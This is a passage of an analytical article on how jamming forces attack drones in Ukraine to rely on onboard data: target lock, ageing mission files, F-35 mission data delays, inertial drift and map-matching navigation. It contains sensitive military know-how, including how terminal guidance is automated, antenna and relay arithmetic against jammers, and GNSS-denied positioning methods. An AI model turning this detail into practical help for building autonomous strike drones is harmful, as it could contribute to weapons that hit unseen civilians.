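# Corrupted data in semi-autonomous attack drones cut off by jamming

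## Semi-autonomous attack drones and what jamming does to them

An attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive charge to a target and, in most designs, blows up with it. The small drones used in large numbers on the front line in Ukraine depend on radio. A pilot on the ground watches live video from a camera in the nose and sends back steering commands, while satellite navigation such as GPS can supply the aircraft's position. Jamming, which means transmitting noise so that a receiver cannot use a radio signal, can cut off the video, the commands and the satellite positioning in mid-flight. Russian and Ukrainian engineers have responded by moving part of the pilot's work into onboard software, so that the aircraft can finish an attack without a link. It then has only its sensors and its onboard data, which is everything stored at launch that the software relies on: maps,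 coordinates, target descriptions, limits of time and area, and the trained model that recognises objects. If any of this data is wrong, nobody can correct it while the link is down.

Much of the public detail on the Ukrainian systems comes from interviews. Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), drew on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers for her March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She writes that Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI functions that year. AI software was still rare at that point.

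### One attack, from launch to impact

Manufacturers told CSIS that one of the most widely used targeting systems is the VGI-9, an add-on for first-person-view (FPV) drones, the small aircraft that a pilot flies through an onboard camera. The targeting function stays off unless a person enters a PIN code before launch. The pilot then flies the drone using the video feed. The screen also shows the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and a value around zero means that jamming has badly disrupted the connection. The pilot can switch on a cruise mode, which holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. During this stretch the software keeps the last heading a person gave it, even if that heading is wrong, and makes no decisions of its own.

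The pilot also searches for the target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock, which is the last decision in the attack that a person has to make. The onboard software then flies the final approach. The pilot can still adjust the aim while the link holds, for example towards the thinner armour of a tank, but if the link fails, the software completes the dive without further human input. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) described this as still the general pattern, with pilots flying by hand and neural networks recognising objects and steering the last stretch.

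With long-range strike drones, people make the decisions much earlier. Planners lay out a route that usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and the aircraft has to cross a strip of jammers some 60 km wide along the Russian border. During the flight, an onboard computer compares the camera image with satellite and terrain data that the crew loaded beforehand. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone of this class, told CSIS that he receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages for a target more than 1,250 km away, and that he does not know the people who write the analysis behind it. The Lyutyi's final approach was still mainly manual, and Ukrainian officials declined to explain how the aircraft keeps its link at that distance. The mission file is the part of such a plan that goes into the aircraft for one flight, such as the route, target, boundaries and time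 limits.

How much a drone relies on stored data depends largely on when it loses its link. An FPV drone that loses contact just after its pilot has marked a truck needs little more than a tracker that can follow the truck. A long-range drone that loses contact at the border, with no pilot to take over at the other end, needs its mission file, maps and trained model to be correct for the next thousand kilometres.

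### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

Most people in this field start from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's policy directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Its software may find, track and rank targets, time the shot and steer the approach, as long as a person chooses what to attack. A weapon can count as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it, but jamming can take away the supervisor's ability to do so.

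Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and excludes a type of target, such as a model of tank. A pilot who marks one tank is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, and so is a commander who picks out one column. Someone who draws a box on a map and loads the category "tank" is using an autonomous weapon, because the software will select the targets. According to CSIS, operators of the ZIR kit, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, can upload a mission to find and destroy targets inside a set zone, and the drone can then work without communication. Its model distinguishes object types including infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian cars. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian sources often use the word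 "autonomous" for any uncrewed system with some automatic functions.

The awkward case lies between the marked tank and the box on the map. Some munitions switch on their seeker only when they arrive. The Department of Defense still classes these as semi-autonomous if the users' tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that nothing but the selected targets will be in the seeker's view at that moment. But whether that holds depends on how old the coordinates are. Suppose a commander selects a column of tanks, the column drives off, and a line of farm lorries stops in the same place. The weapon, its software and its legal category are all exactly as before, and what the seeker finds is lorries. The definition turns on what people intended, and intention is no protection against a stale mission file. (The same directive requires a weapon that cannot keep to the intended time and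 area to break off or get further input from an operator, which is hard to do on a jammed link.)

Some militaries may no longer limit themselves to semi-autonomous systems. In March 2025 Bondar wrote that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. By the time of a later CSIS podcast, *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, she had published a report claiming that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous uncrewed system in combat.

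### What each kind of interference takes away

"Jamming" covers several different losses, and news reports tend to run them together.

The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone. The receiver is on the drone, so interference from a jammer beside the target gets stronger as the drone approaches. If the control link is lost while the video still works, the pilot can watch the attack but cannot steer the drone, change its target or call off the attack.

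The video link runs from the drone to the pilot, so its receiver is at the pilot's end or on a relay. A pilot who loses only the video can still send commands but has nothing to base them on. Both links often fail together. Many Ukrainian drones now connect to their operators through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, a Ukrainian interviewee describes fitting it to fixed-wing attack drones. Russia has built a jammer that tracks a passing Starlink satellite and scrambles the terminals below over an area of up to 20 km², according to Euromaidan Press' *Third one down*.

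Losing satellite navigation matters less to a pilot with good video, who can follow roads and rivers. A drone flying a stored route needs another way to determine its position. It can use inertial navigation, which calculates position from measured acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, but the error grows with time. Or it can match camera images against stored pictures of the ground, as Russia's Geran drones can, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026).

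Spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver accepts as real, works differently from all of these. A jammed navigation receiver gives no position, and the software can treat that gap as a cue to switch to a backup. A spoofed receiver gives a false position that looks normal, so the drone will still fly to the wrong place even if its stored map and target coordinates are perfect.

Jammers also vary in range. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 m around a valuable asset, and larger installations that reach much further. Some losses have causes other than enemy jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, has complained that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

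The attack on Kyiv of 2 December 2026 combined two of these losses, if the Ukrainian account is right. Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser on defence technology, said that one "dome" of jamming over the city blocked satellite navigation and another blocked radio control, so the Russian drones attacked more or less anywhere, on their own guidance. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) lists four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy among the damage, and UA.News' *Russia attacked Ukraine with strike drones; air defense forces destroyed 76 targets* (2026) later reported ten deaths. Beskrestnov's post, as quoted in UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system* (2026), cites the day's events as evidence, meaning the scatter of the damage. But the Air Force statement in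 UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026) mentions drones that crashed in the city after air defences hit them, which would also scatter damage. If Beskrestnov is right, the drones were selecting targets themselves and, under the American definition, acting as autonomous weapons.

### Target lock

Target lock is software that keeps following an object the operator has marked, even after the link is lost. Ukrainian units used it widely in 2025 and 2026. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, called it very useful in an interview with Business Insider, relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. He said operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, partly because of Russian jamming and partly because of the way many of the drones are built. For example, the Hornet, an American-designed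 strike drone with a Starlink terminal, can lose its satellite connection in a steep dive or hard turn even without jamming.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated its version to CSIS. The module costs around $50 to $100 and contains a camera and a small computer. The pilot finds a moving truck in the zoomed part of the picture and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the target's movement, another flies the drone, and a separate neural network continually updates the target's outline. Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the drone maker Buntar Aerospace, called the final lock and approach relatively easy to automate and suggested OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, as a starting point.

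Onboard targeting software works against local jammers because it can recognise a target from beyond their range. CSIS gives its average recognition range in combat as 1 km, up from 300 m in earlier versions, while a portable jammer covers 200 to 300 m. The pilot can therefore mark the target while the drone is still well outside the jammed area and let the software guide it through. The earlier range left almost no margin for this.

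The lock preserves the operator's choice, even if it was a mistake. If the pilot took a civilian lorry for a military one, the software will follow the civilian lorry, and the pilot can't correct the error once the link is gone. At least one manufacturer, the Latvian company Origin Robotics, has its Blaze interceptor destroy itself rather than continue when the link breaks.

Some drones that news reports group with these systems do more than follow a target marked by a pilot. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to positions near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting a target. A stored route and target description thus replaced the pilot's mark used in a target lock. The Hornet may also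 belong in this group. It reportedly identifies targets automatically, though Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* adds that the precise role of its AI is very difficult to know.

### How much the hit rate improves

A widely quoted CSIS estimate is that about 10 to 20 percent of strikes succeed without autonomous navigation, and about 70 to 80 percent succeed with it. "Autonomous navigation" is slightly broader than target lock, but for FPV drones its main part is the guided final approach after the lock. The figures come from interviews, and Bondar writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. Some of these practitioners may well sell the equipment, and their shared estimate is much weaker evidence than a trial with matched missions.

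The figures are also only loosely consistent. Bondar summarises the gain as three to four times, which assumes a baseline of 20 percent; from 10 percent, it would be seven or eight times. Front-line operators gave her success rates of 10 to 15 percent for most cheap FPV missions but 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. Compared with those pilots, the gain is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) highlights the companion claim that one or two drones can now hit a target that previously took eight or nine. This is nearly the same estimate in another form, so it should not count as separate confirmation. At a success rate of 75 percent, a unit needs on average 1/0.75, or about 1.3, drones per hit, and eight or nine drones per hit corresponds to a success rate of 11 to 13 percent.

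A large improvement is still very plausible, since the software removes both the signal loss and much of the need for pilot skill. But "success" here means reaching the target within what operators call a reasonable radius, and the figures don't measure how often a drone hit something its operator would not have chosen.

### Corrupted data and poor data

Corrupted data are data that someone or something has altered from what was intended, by accident or on purpose. Suppose a planner enters a latitude of 48.51 degrees and a faulty transfer writes 48.57 into the drone's mission file. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, so the error moves the target by nearly 7 km. Anyone who compares the file with the planner's original will find the fault.

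Poor data are stored exactly as intended but are wrong, incomplete, outdated or unlike the place where the aircraft uses them. Comparing copies does not help, because the original has the same defect. CSIS describes a case from 2022 in software for analysts on the ground. A volunteer team that later joined Ukraine's Ministry of Defence trained recognition models to follow Russian vehicles, using footage from fixed cameras along main roads. Then Russian forces withdrew from the north, vehicles stopped moving freely in most areas, and the footage that needed analysis came from drones, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes. The models became less useful although they had not changed. The team saw this happening and built new datasets and smaller models for particular kinds of footage. A drone that has lost its link over the front cannot receive a new model, so it has to use the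 one its crew loaded that morning.

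## The data an isolated aircraft carries and how they go out of date

Besides the recognition model, the crew loads other data before launch, some of which go out of date faster. Target coordinates record where somebody last saw a vehicle, which may drive off before the drone is launched. A terrain map stays accurate longer because it records hills, which stay in place. Jamming stops corrections to both at the same time, but the coordinates are far more likely to be wrong by the time the drone arrives.

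In a Modern War Institute article, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the US Army Cyber Institute describes a fictional mission that illustrates how much a cut-off drone relies on stored data. A ground unit launches small drones to look for enemy equipment and soon loses contact with them because of jamming. The drones fall back on tasks that their operators programmed before launch. They fly to a series of search areas in a set order, compare camera images with a ranked list of wanted equipment, and work out their position from motion sensors and their surroundings. If the unit's priorities change, or the enemy moves to a wood outside the search areas, the drones carry on with the old plan. Corbett writes that the underlying technologies exist but that no single military drone yet combines them.

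Corbett's mission needs only some of the data an aircraft can carry. The ageing rates below are rough estimates, not measurements, based on how often what each item describes tends to change.

| Onboard data | Use | Usual source | How fast they age | What a connected operator would correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route and coordinates | Reaching the target and avoiding air defences | Planners, from reconnaissance | Minutes for a vehicle, years for a refinery | Redirects the aircraft when the target or a threat has moved |
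| Maps and terrain heights | Staying clear of the ground and estimating position | Satellite and aerial surveys | Years for hills, days for buildings under shelling | Steers round a new mast or crane |
| Reference images | Matching the camera view to a known place | Satellite and aerial photographs | Hours after snow or flooding, otherwise months | Recognises the place anyway and corrects the course |
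| Target descriptions | Defining which objects or signals count as targets | Intelligence analysts | Months, or overnight if the enemy changes equipment | Rejects a false match |
| Model weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) | Turning images into labels such as "tank" or "car" | Developers, from labelled footage | The weights stay fixed, but the battlefield changes over weeks and seasons | Overrides a wrong label |
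| Protected sites | Keeping strikes away from hospitals, schools and shelters | Military no-strike lists | Years for a hospital, hours for a new shelter | Calls off the attack on hearing of a new site |
| Boundaries and time limits | Confining where and when the aircraft may attack | Commanders' orders | Minutes to days, as troops move or orders change | Moves the boundary or shortens the time allowed |
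| Sensor calibration | Turning raw readings into angles, speeds and distances | Factory measurements and pre-flight checks | Minutes as temperature changes, at once after a hard knock | Steers against a steady pull to one side |
| Clock | Enforcing time limits and timing each stage of the flight | Satellite time or a ground computer | Roughly a second a day for a cheap quartz clock | Rarely anything, since satellite signals normally reset it |

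An aircraft with a good camera could in principle detect that a lorry has left or that a bridge is down, but no camera can show that a commander has moved a boundary, that a ceasefire began at noon, or that 200 people are sleeping in the basement of a school that looks closed. People communicate these facts through orders, lists and phone calls, and a drone in flight can get them only over a link.

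The data also start to age well before launch. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019), a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, divides the path of military data into creation, collection, organisation and use. Each stage takes time. Suppose a satellite photographs a depot at 6:00, an analyst files the picture at 8:00, a planner copies the coordinates into a mission file at 10:00, and the drone arrives at 14:00. On arrival, the file's date stamp would be four hours old, but the information in the file would be eight hours old.

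### How jamming makes a small error last

Most errors in a mission file do little harm while the link works, because the pilot can correct them by eye. Suppose the stored coordinates of a parked lorry are 80 m out. The pilot reaches the area, sees the lorry off to the left and steers towards it, which takes a second or two. If the link fails before the pilot has seen the lorry, the error goes uncorrected and the drone hits a point 80 m away.

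Jamming also tends to make the stored data harder to check. Satellite positioning would normally reveal a misaligned map, but a jammer can block it along with the video. The aircraft therefore relies most on its stored data when it has the fewest ways to test them. Inertial navigation helps for a while, but its error grows with time.

Units that fly these drones may gradually come to think their data files are more accurate than they are if pilots routinely steer out small errors, because those errors then hardly show in the results. The units discover the problem on flights where the pilot can't make corrections.

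### A simple model of ageing

How likely is a stored fact to be still true when the drone arrives? The simplest useful estimate is

P(still valid) = e^(−t/T)

where t is the time since the last update, T is the mean time before the fact changes, and e is about 2.718. The formula follows from assuming that the chance of a change is the same in every minute. If a vehicle stays put for 30 minutes on average, the chance that it leaves in any one minute is about 1 in 30. The chance that it stays through ten such minutes is then (29/30)^10, or about 71%. Cutting the time into ever shorter steps gives the exponential formula and a slightly higher figure, 72%. After 40 minutes the chance is 26%, and the halfway point comes at about 21 minutes.

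Each new observation of the target resets t to zero. A pilot with working video gets many observations a second, so T hardly matters, but t keeps growing once the link fails.

This explains much of the difference between short-range and long-range drones. An FPV drone flying its last kilometre at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds. A vehicle that stays in place for 30 minutes on average has a 2% chance of driving off in that time, and target lock would follow it if it did. A long-range drone flying 1,250 km at an assumed 150 km/h takes more than eight hours, and the chance that the same vehicle is still there when it arrives is less than one in ten million. Without a later update, planners can sensibly send such a drone only against a target that stays in place for months or years, such as a refinery or an airfield.

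Some of the model's assumptions are poor. It assumes that the fact was true at the last update, so it doesn't account for data that were already wrong. It also assumes that the chance of a change is constant, so a vehicle that has been parked for an hour is no more likely to leave in the next minute than one that has just arrived. But soldiers often work to a routine. A launcher crew that always packs up exactly 30 minutes after arriving will certainly be there after 10 minutes and gone after 40, although its mean stay is the same 30 minutes.

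An average can also mislead when it combines groups that behave differently. If half the vehicles on a road stay for 5 minutes on average and the other half for 55, the mean is again 30 minutes, but only 48% of them are still there after 10 minutes, compared with 72% in the simple model. A planner who knows T to the minute, but not which kind of vehicle is in the picture, will be much too confident that it is still there after 10 minutes.

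### Civilians arriving at a target

The same formula applies to the fact "there are no civilians here", with T as the mean time before somebody arrives. Suppose T is 60 minutes on a particular street. Ten minutes after the last clear view, the chance that nobody has arrived is 85%, and after 40 minutes it is 51%. If a commander wants at least a 95% chance that nobody has arrived, the last clear view can be no more than about 3 minutes old.

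Both facts must still hold for the attack to go as intended. If vehicle departures and civilian arrivals are independent, the chance that both hold after 40 minutes is 26% times 51%, or about 14%. If the vehicle has left and nothing else has taken its place, the attacker may lose only a drone. But if civilians have arrived beside a vehicle that stayed, the coordinates, map and target description are all still correct, and the drone can hit exactly what its operator chose and kill people the operator never saw.

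The simple model can be too pessimistic here because people also leave. If, on average, groups arrive 60 minutes after the previous group left and stay for 20, the street is empty 75% of the time in the long run, and the chance that it is empty t minutes after a clear view is 0.75 + 0.25e^(−t/15). After 40 minutes this gives 77%, where the simple formula gave 51%. By then the old observation adds almost nothing to the long-run figure of 75%.

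The constant rate is the weakest assumption for civilians. People come to a market in the morning and to a bus stop when the bus is due, and a first explosion can bring neighbours and rescuers running to the place where a second drone is about to arrive. An average taken over a quiet week would not include such a rush.

### The F-35's mission data files

Target descriptions take much longer to update than a pair of coordinates, which a planner can replace in a minute. The best public record of this work concerns a crewed aircraft, the American F-35 fighter. Its sensors depend on a mission data load, a set of files that controls how the sensors search and contains the parameters for identifying what they detect, including friendly and enemy radars. A laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida makes a separate load for each major region where the aircraft may operate. DOT&E, the Pentagon's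 office for operational testing, described the work in its fiscal year 2020 report. The laboratory must be able to modify the loads quickly because new intelligence about threats often makes existing ones out of date.

In practice, delivering one fully verified load took 12 to 15 months, according to the fiscal 2017 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The laboratory was using cumbersome software tools and outdated or incomplete hardware. The Pentagon had set aside $45 million for upgrades in 2014 and 2015, but the F-35 programme office had not started the contracts.

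By 2020 the laboratory had better tools, but DOT&E still expected it to fall further behind. Each of its two test lines could simulate radar signals on eight high-fidelity channels, up from three. The programme's own 2014 study had recommended 16 to 20. With too few channels, engineers can't reproduce the crowded mix of signals around a modern air defence system. The programme office had also cut funding for testing new loads in flight. The office planned new aircraft software every six months, and the laboratory had to support several versions of the hardware, each of which could stay in service for years.

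The process has since become faster. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, Colonel Larry Fenner, who commanded the wing responsible for this work, said that reprogramming had once happened "maybe annually or semi-annually". The US Naval Air Systems Command said that reprogramming typically took three months and that a rush job for a Marine squadron took six weeks (NAVAIR, 2024). The test office's newer reports contain little about the backlog. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* mentions only that testers had begun looking for cyber weaknesses in the laboratory, and DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, covering fiscal 2025, does not discuss mission data. The 2020 backlog may no longer exist in that form.

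The ageing model shows how the delay can affect accuracy. Suppose the stored description of one enemy radar stays correct for a year on average, and analysts freeze its content when work on the load begins. The chance that the description is still correct on delivery is 89% after six weeks of production, 78% after three months, and between 29% and 37% after 12 to 15 months. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, since the laboratory can add intelligence during production, and the 2017 figure was for a load for formal testing on new software, which takes longer than a routine update. Still, a load can pass every check and be partly out of date before its first flight.

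Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded a fighter wing deployed to Europe in 2022, recalled in Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023) that his jet failed to identify an SA-20, a Russian-made air defence system. He knew from intelligence that it was there, but it may have been operating in a mode reserved for war that the Americans had not seen before. The jet recorded an unknown object, and ground personnel updated the data and loaded them back into the aircraft. After that, NATO aircraft could identify and locate the system.

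That repair relied on a pilot who knew the stored data were wrong and an aircraft that came home with a recording. A jammed attack drone has no such pilot, and it normally destroys itself at the end of the flight, along with any recording. If the video link was down, the unit gets no pictures of whatever caused the software's error. Jamming can therefore also keep the most useful examples out of the next update.

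Combat feedback improves the files when it reaches the people who build them. An American electronic warfare squadron helped Ukraine build mission data for its F-16 fighters, and Defense One (2024) reported that the squadron would improve the files with data Ukrainians collected in combat. Feedback from foreign customers had traditionally come from training. The team took only two weeks to understand the aircraft's electronic warfare system, which suggests that a small, focused group can move much faster than the F-35 laboratory did in 2017, although the two weeks did not include building and testing the file.

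The F-35 is starting to carry trained models alongside these files. Lockheed Martin (2026), the aircraft's maker, says it has flown an AI model that shows its own identification of an object on the pilot's display. Engineers can edit a single wrong entry in a mission data file, but correcting one mistake in a trained model usually means retraining it and checking that everything else still works.

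### Getting an update through anyway

Jamming is rarely total, and messages can still reach an aircraft in several ways. For short attacks, fibre-optic cable nearly solves the problem. The drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and video and commands travel through the glass, unaffected by radio noise. Corbett notes that pictures from Ukraine show treetops littered with such cable. The drone has to carry the spool, so every extra kilometre of cable leaves less weight for the battery or the explosive, and cable is impractical for a flight of 1,250 km. The cable can also snag or snap, leaving the drone with only its onboard data, like a jammed one.

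A directional antenna can make a drone more sensitive to signals from the operator behind it than to noise from a jammer ahead. Radio power in open air falls with the square of distance, so if the operator's transmitter is 10 km away and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger at the drone. An antenna that is 100 times more sensitive towards the operator offsets this difference. Once the drone is 100 m from the jammer, the jammer's signal is about 12,000 times stronger and the same antenna is no longer enough. The antenna also has to stay pointed at the operator while the drone turns and dives. It doesn't protect the video link, because the operator's own antenna, aimed at the drone, also points at a jammer beside the target.

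On longer flights, distance alone can break the radio link. Over flat ground, a signal between a 10 m mast and a drone flying at 100 m reaches about 54 km before the curve of the Earth blocks it. Relay aircraft can extend this range. Two aircraft at 1,000 m can be roughly 260 km apart, so reaching a target 1,250 km away would take about five hops. If each hop works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works 59% of the time. A satellite network such as Starlink replaces the chain with a link overhead, though a jammer or a steep dive can break that link too.

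One-way broadcast is probably the most robust option for very short messages. The aircraft only listens, so it doesn't reveal its position by transmitting, and the sender can transmit slowly, which lets the receiver gather more energy for each bit and pick the message out of the noise. At 10 bits per second, a 200-bit order to cancel an attack takes 20 seconds to send, but a 10-megabyte recognition model would take about 93 days. The sender also gets no confirmation that the message arrived, and the aircraft needs a reliable way to reject forged messages.

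Larger platforms are easier to update. Lockheed Martin says it has sent software updates over the air to the Aegis combat system on deployed US Navy ships, but a ship has room for large antennas and can wait for a good connection. A small drone could turn back to find a connection. In Corbett's scenario, a drone that has found a target flies back towards the place where it lost contact, reports the location and receives new instructions. This suits a reconnaissance drone with battery to spare. If the trip back takes ten minutes and the return to the target another ten, a target vehicle that stays in one place for 30 minutes on average has only about an even chance of still being there.

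These links help only if somebody has a correction to send. If the drone's own camera was the only view of the street, operators on the ground can't broadcast that a family has just walked into it. A second drone watching from outside the jammed area or a soldier who can see the street could supply that information.

Where someone is watching, even an unreliable link helps a lot. If correct updates get through at random, once every R minutes on average, the average chance that a fact is still valid is T/(T + R). For the 30-minute vehicle, an update every 5 minutes gives 86%, and one every 30 minutes gives 50%. Real updates arrive less evenly, mostly while the drone is far from the jammers, and the longest gap tends to come just before impact. An expiry time in the mission file can limit how long the aircraft acts on old facts during that gap, but it can't supply new ones.

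## Navigating by stored maps when satellite signals fail

A drone needs a good estimate of its own position to use most of its mission file. The file stores waypoints, boundaries and no-strike sites such as hospitals as coordinates, and the software has to work out how far away they are. If jamming blocks the satellite signals, the drone usually estimates its position from its own movements and then corrects the estimate with a stored map. Any error in the estimate also affects the locations the drone reports. In the mission that Corbett imagined for the Modern War Institute, the drone calculates a target's coordinates from its own estimated position, so if that estimate is 300 m off, the reported target will be roughly 300 m off as well.

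### Inertial navigation and drift

An inertial unit contains accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The software adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get the change in position, and any constant error goes through both sums. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b (its bias), the velocity is wrong by bt after t seconds and the position is wrong by

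½bt²

If an accelerometer has a constant error of about 0.0098 m/s², one thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the position error is about 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten if nothing corrects it.

Gyroscopes can cause even larger errors. The software uses them to keep track of which way is down, so that it can subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings. If its vertical is off by 0.06 degrees, about a thousandth of gravity leaks into the horizontal reading and has the same effect as the bias above. A gyroscope with a constant bias makes this tilt grow, and the position error then grows with the cube of time. A bias of 10 degrees per hour gives about 17 m after one minute and 17 km after ten. (These formulas suit the first ten minutes or so. Over hours, the correction for gravity turns a constant accelerometer error into a slow swing, which for b = 0.001 g never exceeds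 about 13 km.)

Other sensors slow the drift. An airspeed sensor and a compass give a separate estimate of movement, but only relative to the air, so an unmeasured crosswind of 10 m/s carries the aircraft 36 km sideways in an hour. A downward-facing camera can measure how the ground shifts between frames, a method called visual odometry, but this also drifts without limit (Dhaouadi, Bauer and colleagues, 2026, *OrthoTrack*). A single camera also can't determine how far the aircraft has moved, because a short movement over near ground looks the same as a long one over distant ground. All these methods measure changes in position, so each error stays in the total until the aircraft recognises something whose position it has stored.

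### Matching the ground to a stored map

Terrain matching works where the ground has hills. A barometer measures the aircraft's height above sea level and a radar or laser altimeter measures its height above the ground, so the difference is the height of the ground. The software compares a series of these ground heights along the flight path with the stored map at many candidate positions and gives each position a score, such as the sum of the squared differences.

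Suppose the aircraft measures ground heights of 120, 135, 150 and 140 m. At one candidate position, the map has heights of 121, 134, 152 and 139 m, so the squared differences add up to a score of 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 7. Another position has heights of 118, 128, 149 and 150 m and scores 154. The software picks the position with the lower score and passes it to the navigation system as a fix. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) presents a winning system from the SPRIN-D Challenge that compares slopes instead of raw heights, so a constant altitude error cancels out. In one test flight, the team deliberately started the software 32 m from the true position, and it had recovered by the end of the flight.

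Image matching follows the same steps with pictures. According to *NGPS* (2026), the view straight down from 60 to 150 m or more above the ground is similar enough to a satellite image for a neural network to match features between the two. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company compares the camera view with a map to make the final correction to the target.

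Appearance changes with light and season, so Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, match the layout of buildings instead. A neural network marks the buildings in each camera frame, and the software joins the frames into a small local map. It draws triangles between neighbouring buildings, describes each triangle by its angles, its perimeter and the shapes of the buildings at its corners, and looks for similar groups of triangles in a public database of building outlines. Each similar group counts as a vote for one square of a 100 m grid. True matches pile up in the same square, while accidental ones scatter. The software then rescores the 20 leading positions with

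J = M / (Q + R − M)

where Q is the number of buildings the drone has seen, R is the number the map shows in the area that would be in view, and M is the number that pair up. If the drone has seen 90 buildings, the map shows 100 and 80 pair up, J is 80/110, or 0.73. Dividing by the unpaired buildings as well stops a dense district from winning merely because almost any pattern would find partners there.

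### How a wrong position gets a good score

The best match can still be wrong, because the true position may score badly or not be among the candidates. On one of Terlizzi and Fathian's flights, the software had already ranked the correct position first when the drone crossed patches of old snow, which the neural network mistook for buildings. The false buildings distorted the surrounding triangles and pushed the correct position down the ranking, though it recovered later in the flight. Missing buildings have a similar effect, and Terlizzi and Fathian report lower reliability where building outlines are missing from the database or in the wrong place. A shelled town could cause the same problem, because the map would still show houses that are now rubble.

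Old images and plain ground cause similar trouble for systems that match appearance. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) reports tests on 9,000 new samples from four cities. Sparse texture, areas that look alike, and differences in season or date between the drone and satellite images all affected accuracy. In a field of identical greenhouses, for example, a system can closely match the drone's image to a greenhouse several rows from the correct one.

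The chance of a false match also grows with the number of grid squares searched. Suppose that each wrong square has a 1 in 100,000 chance of outscoring the true one, independently of the others. A search within 6 km covers about 11,300 squares, and the chance that at least one wrong square outscores the true one is 11%. Within 12 km there are about 45,200 squares, and the chance is 36%. A good inertial estimate reduces this risk by keeping the search area small. But inertial error grows with the square of time, so the search area grows with the fourth power, and doubling the time without a fix makes it 16 times as large. *NGPS* reports that using the estimated velocity to predict where to search next reduced matching failures by 32% at 4 m/s. But if the prediction is badly wrong, the true position lies outside the search area and every possible match is false.

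A shifted map is harder to notice because the buildings still match it perfectly. If every coordinate is stored 200 m too far east, the match score is as high as it would be with a correct map, but the drone's position estimate is also 200 m too far east. If planners took the target's coordinates from the same map, the two errors cancel and the drone still arrives at the right building. If the coordinates came from another source, the drone will hit a point 200 m west of the target.

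Shifts like this can come from ordinary differences between mapping systems. *AeroMap3D* (2026) had to convert American terrain data because the files gave heights above a sea-level surface, whereas satellite navigation gives heights above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth. The conversion is h = H + N, where H is the height in the file, N is the local gap between the two surfaces, and h is the height to use. If N is 30 m and somebody skips this step, an aircraft that measures its altitude from the mathematical model will overestimate its clearance above the ground by 30 m.

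### Weighing the sources and rejecting outliers

Navigation software usually combines its sources with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the position and of how uncertain it is. Between fixes, the filter moves the estimate along using the inertial readings and raises the uncertainty. When a fix arrives, the filter shifts the estimate towards it by a fraction that depends on how accurate each is supposed to be. In one dimension that fraction is

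P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the fix. If the typical errors are 30 m and 10 m, the fraction is 900/1,000, or 0.9. A fix 50 m east of the prediction moves the estimate 45 m east, and the typical error falls to 9.5 m.

Before using a fix, the filter can test whether it is believable:

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

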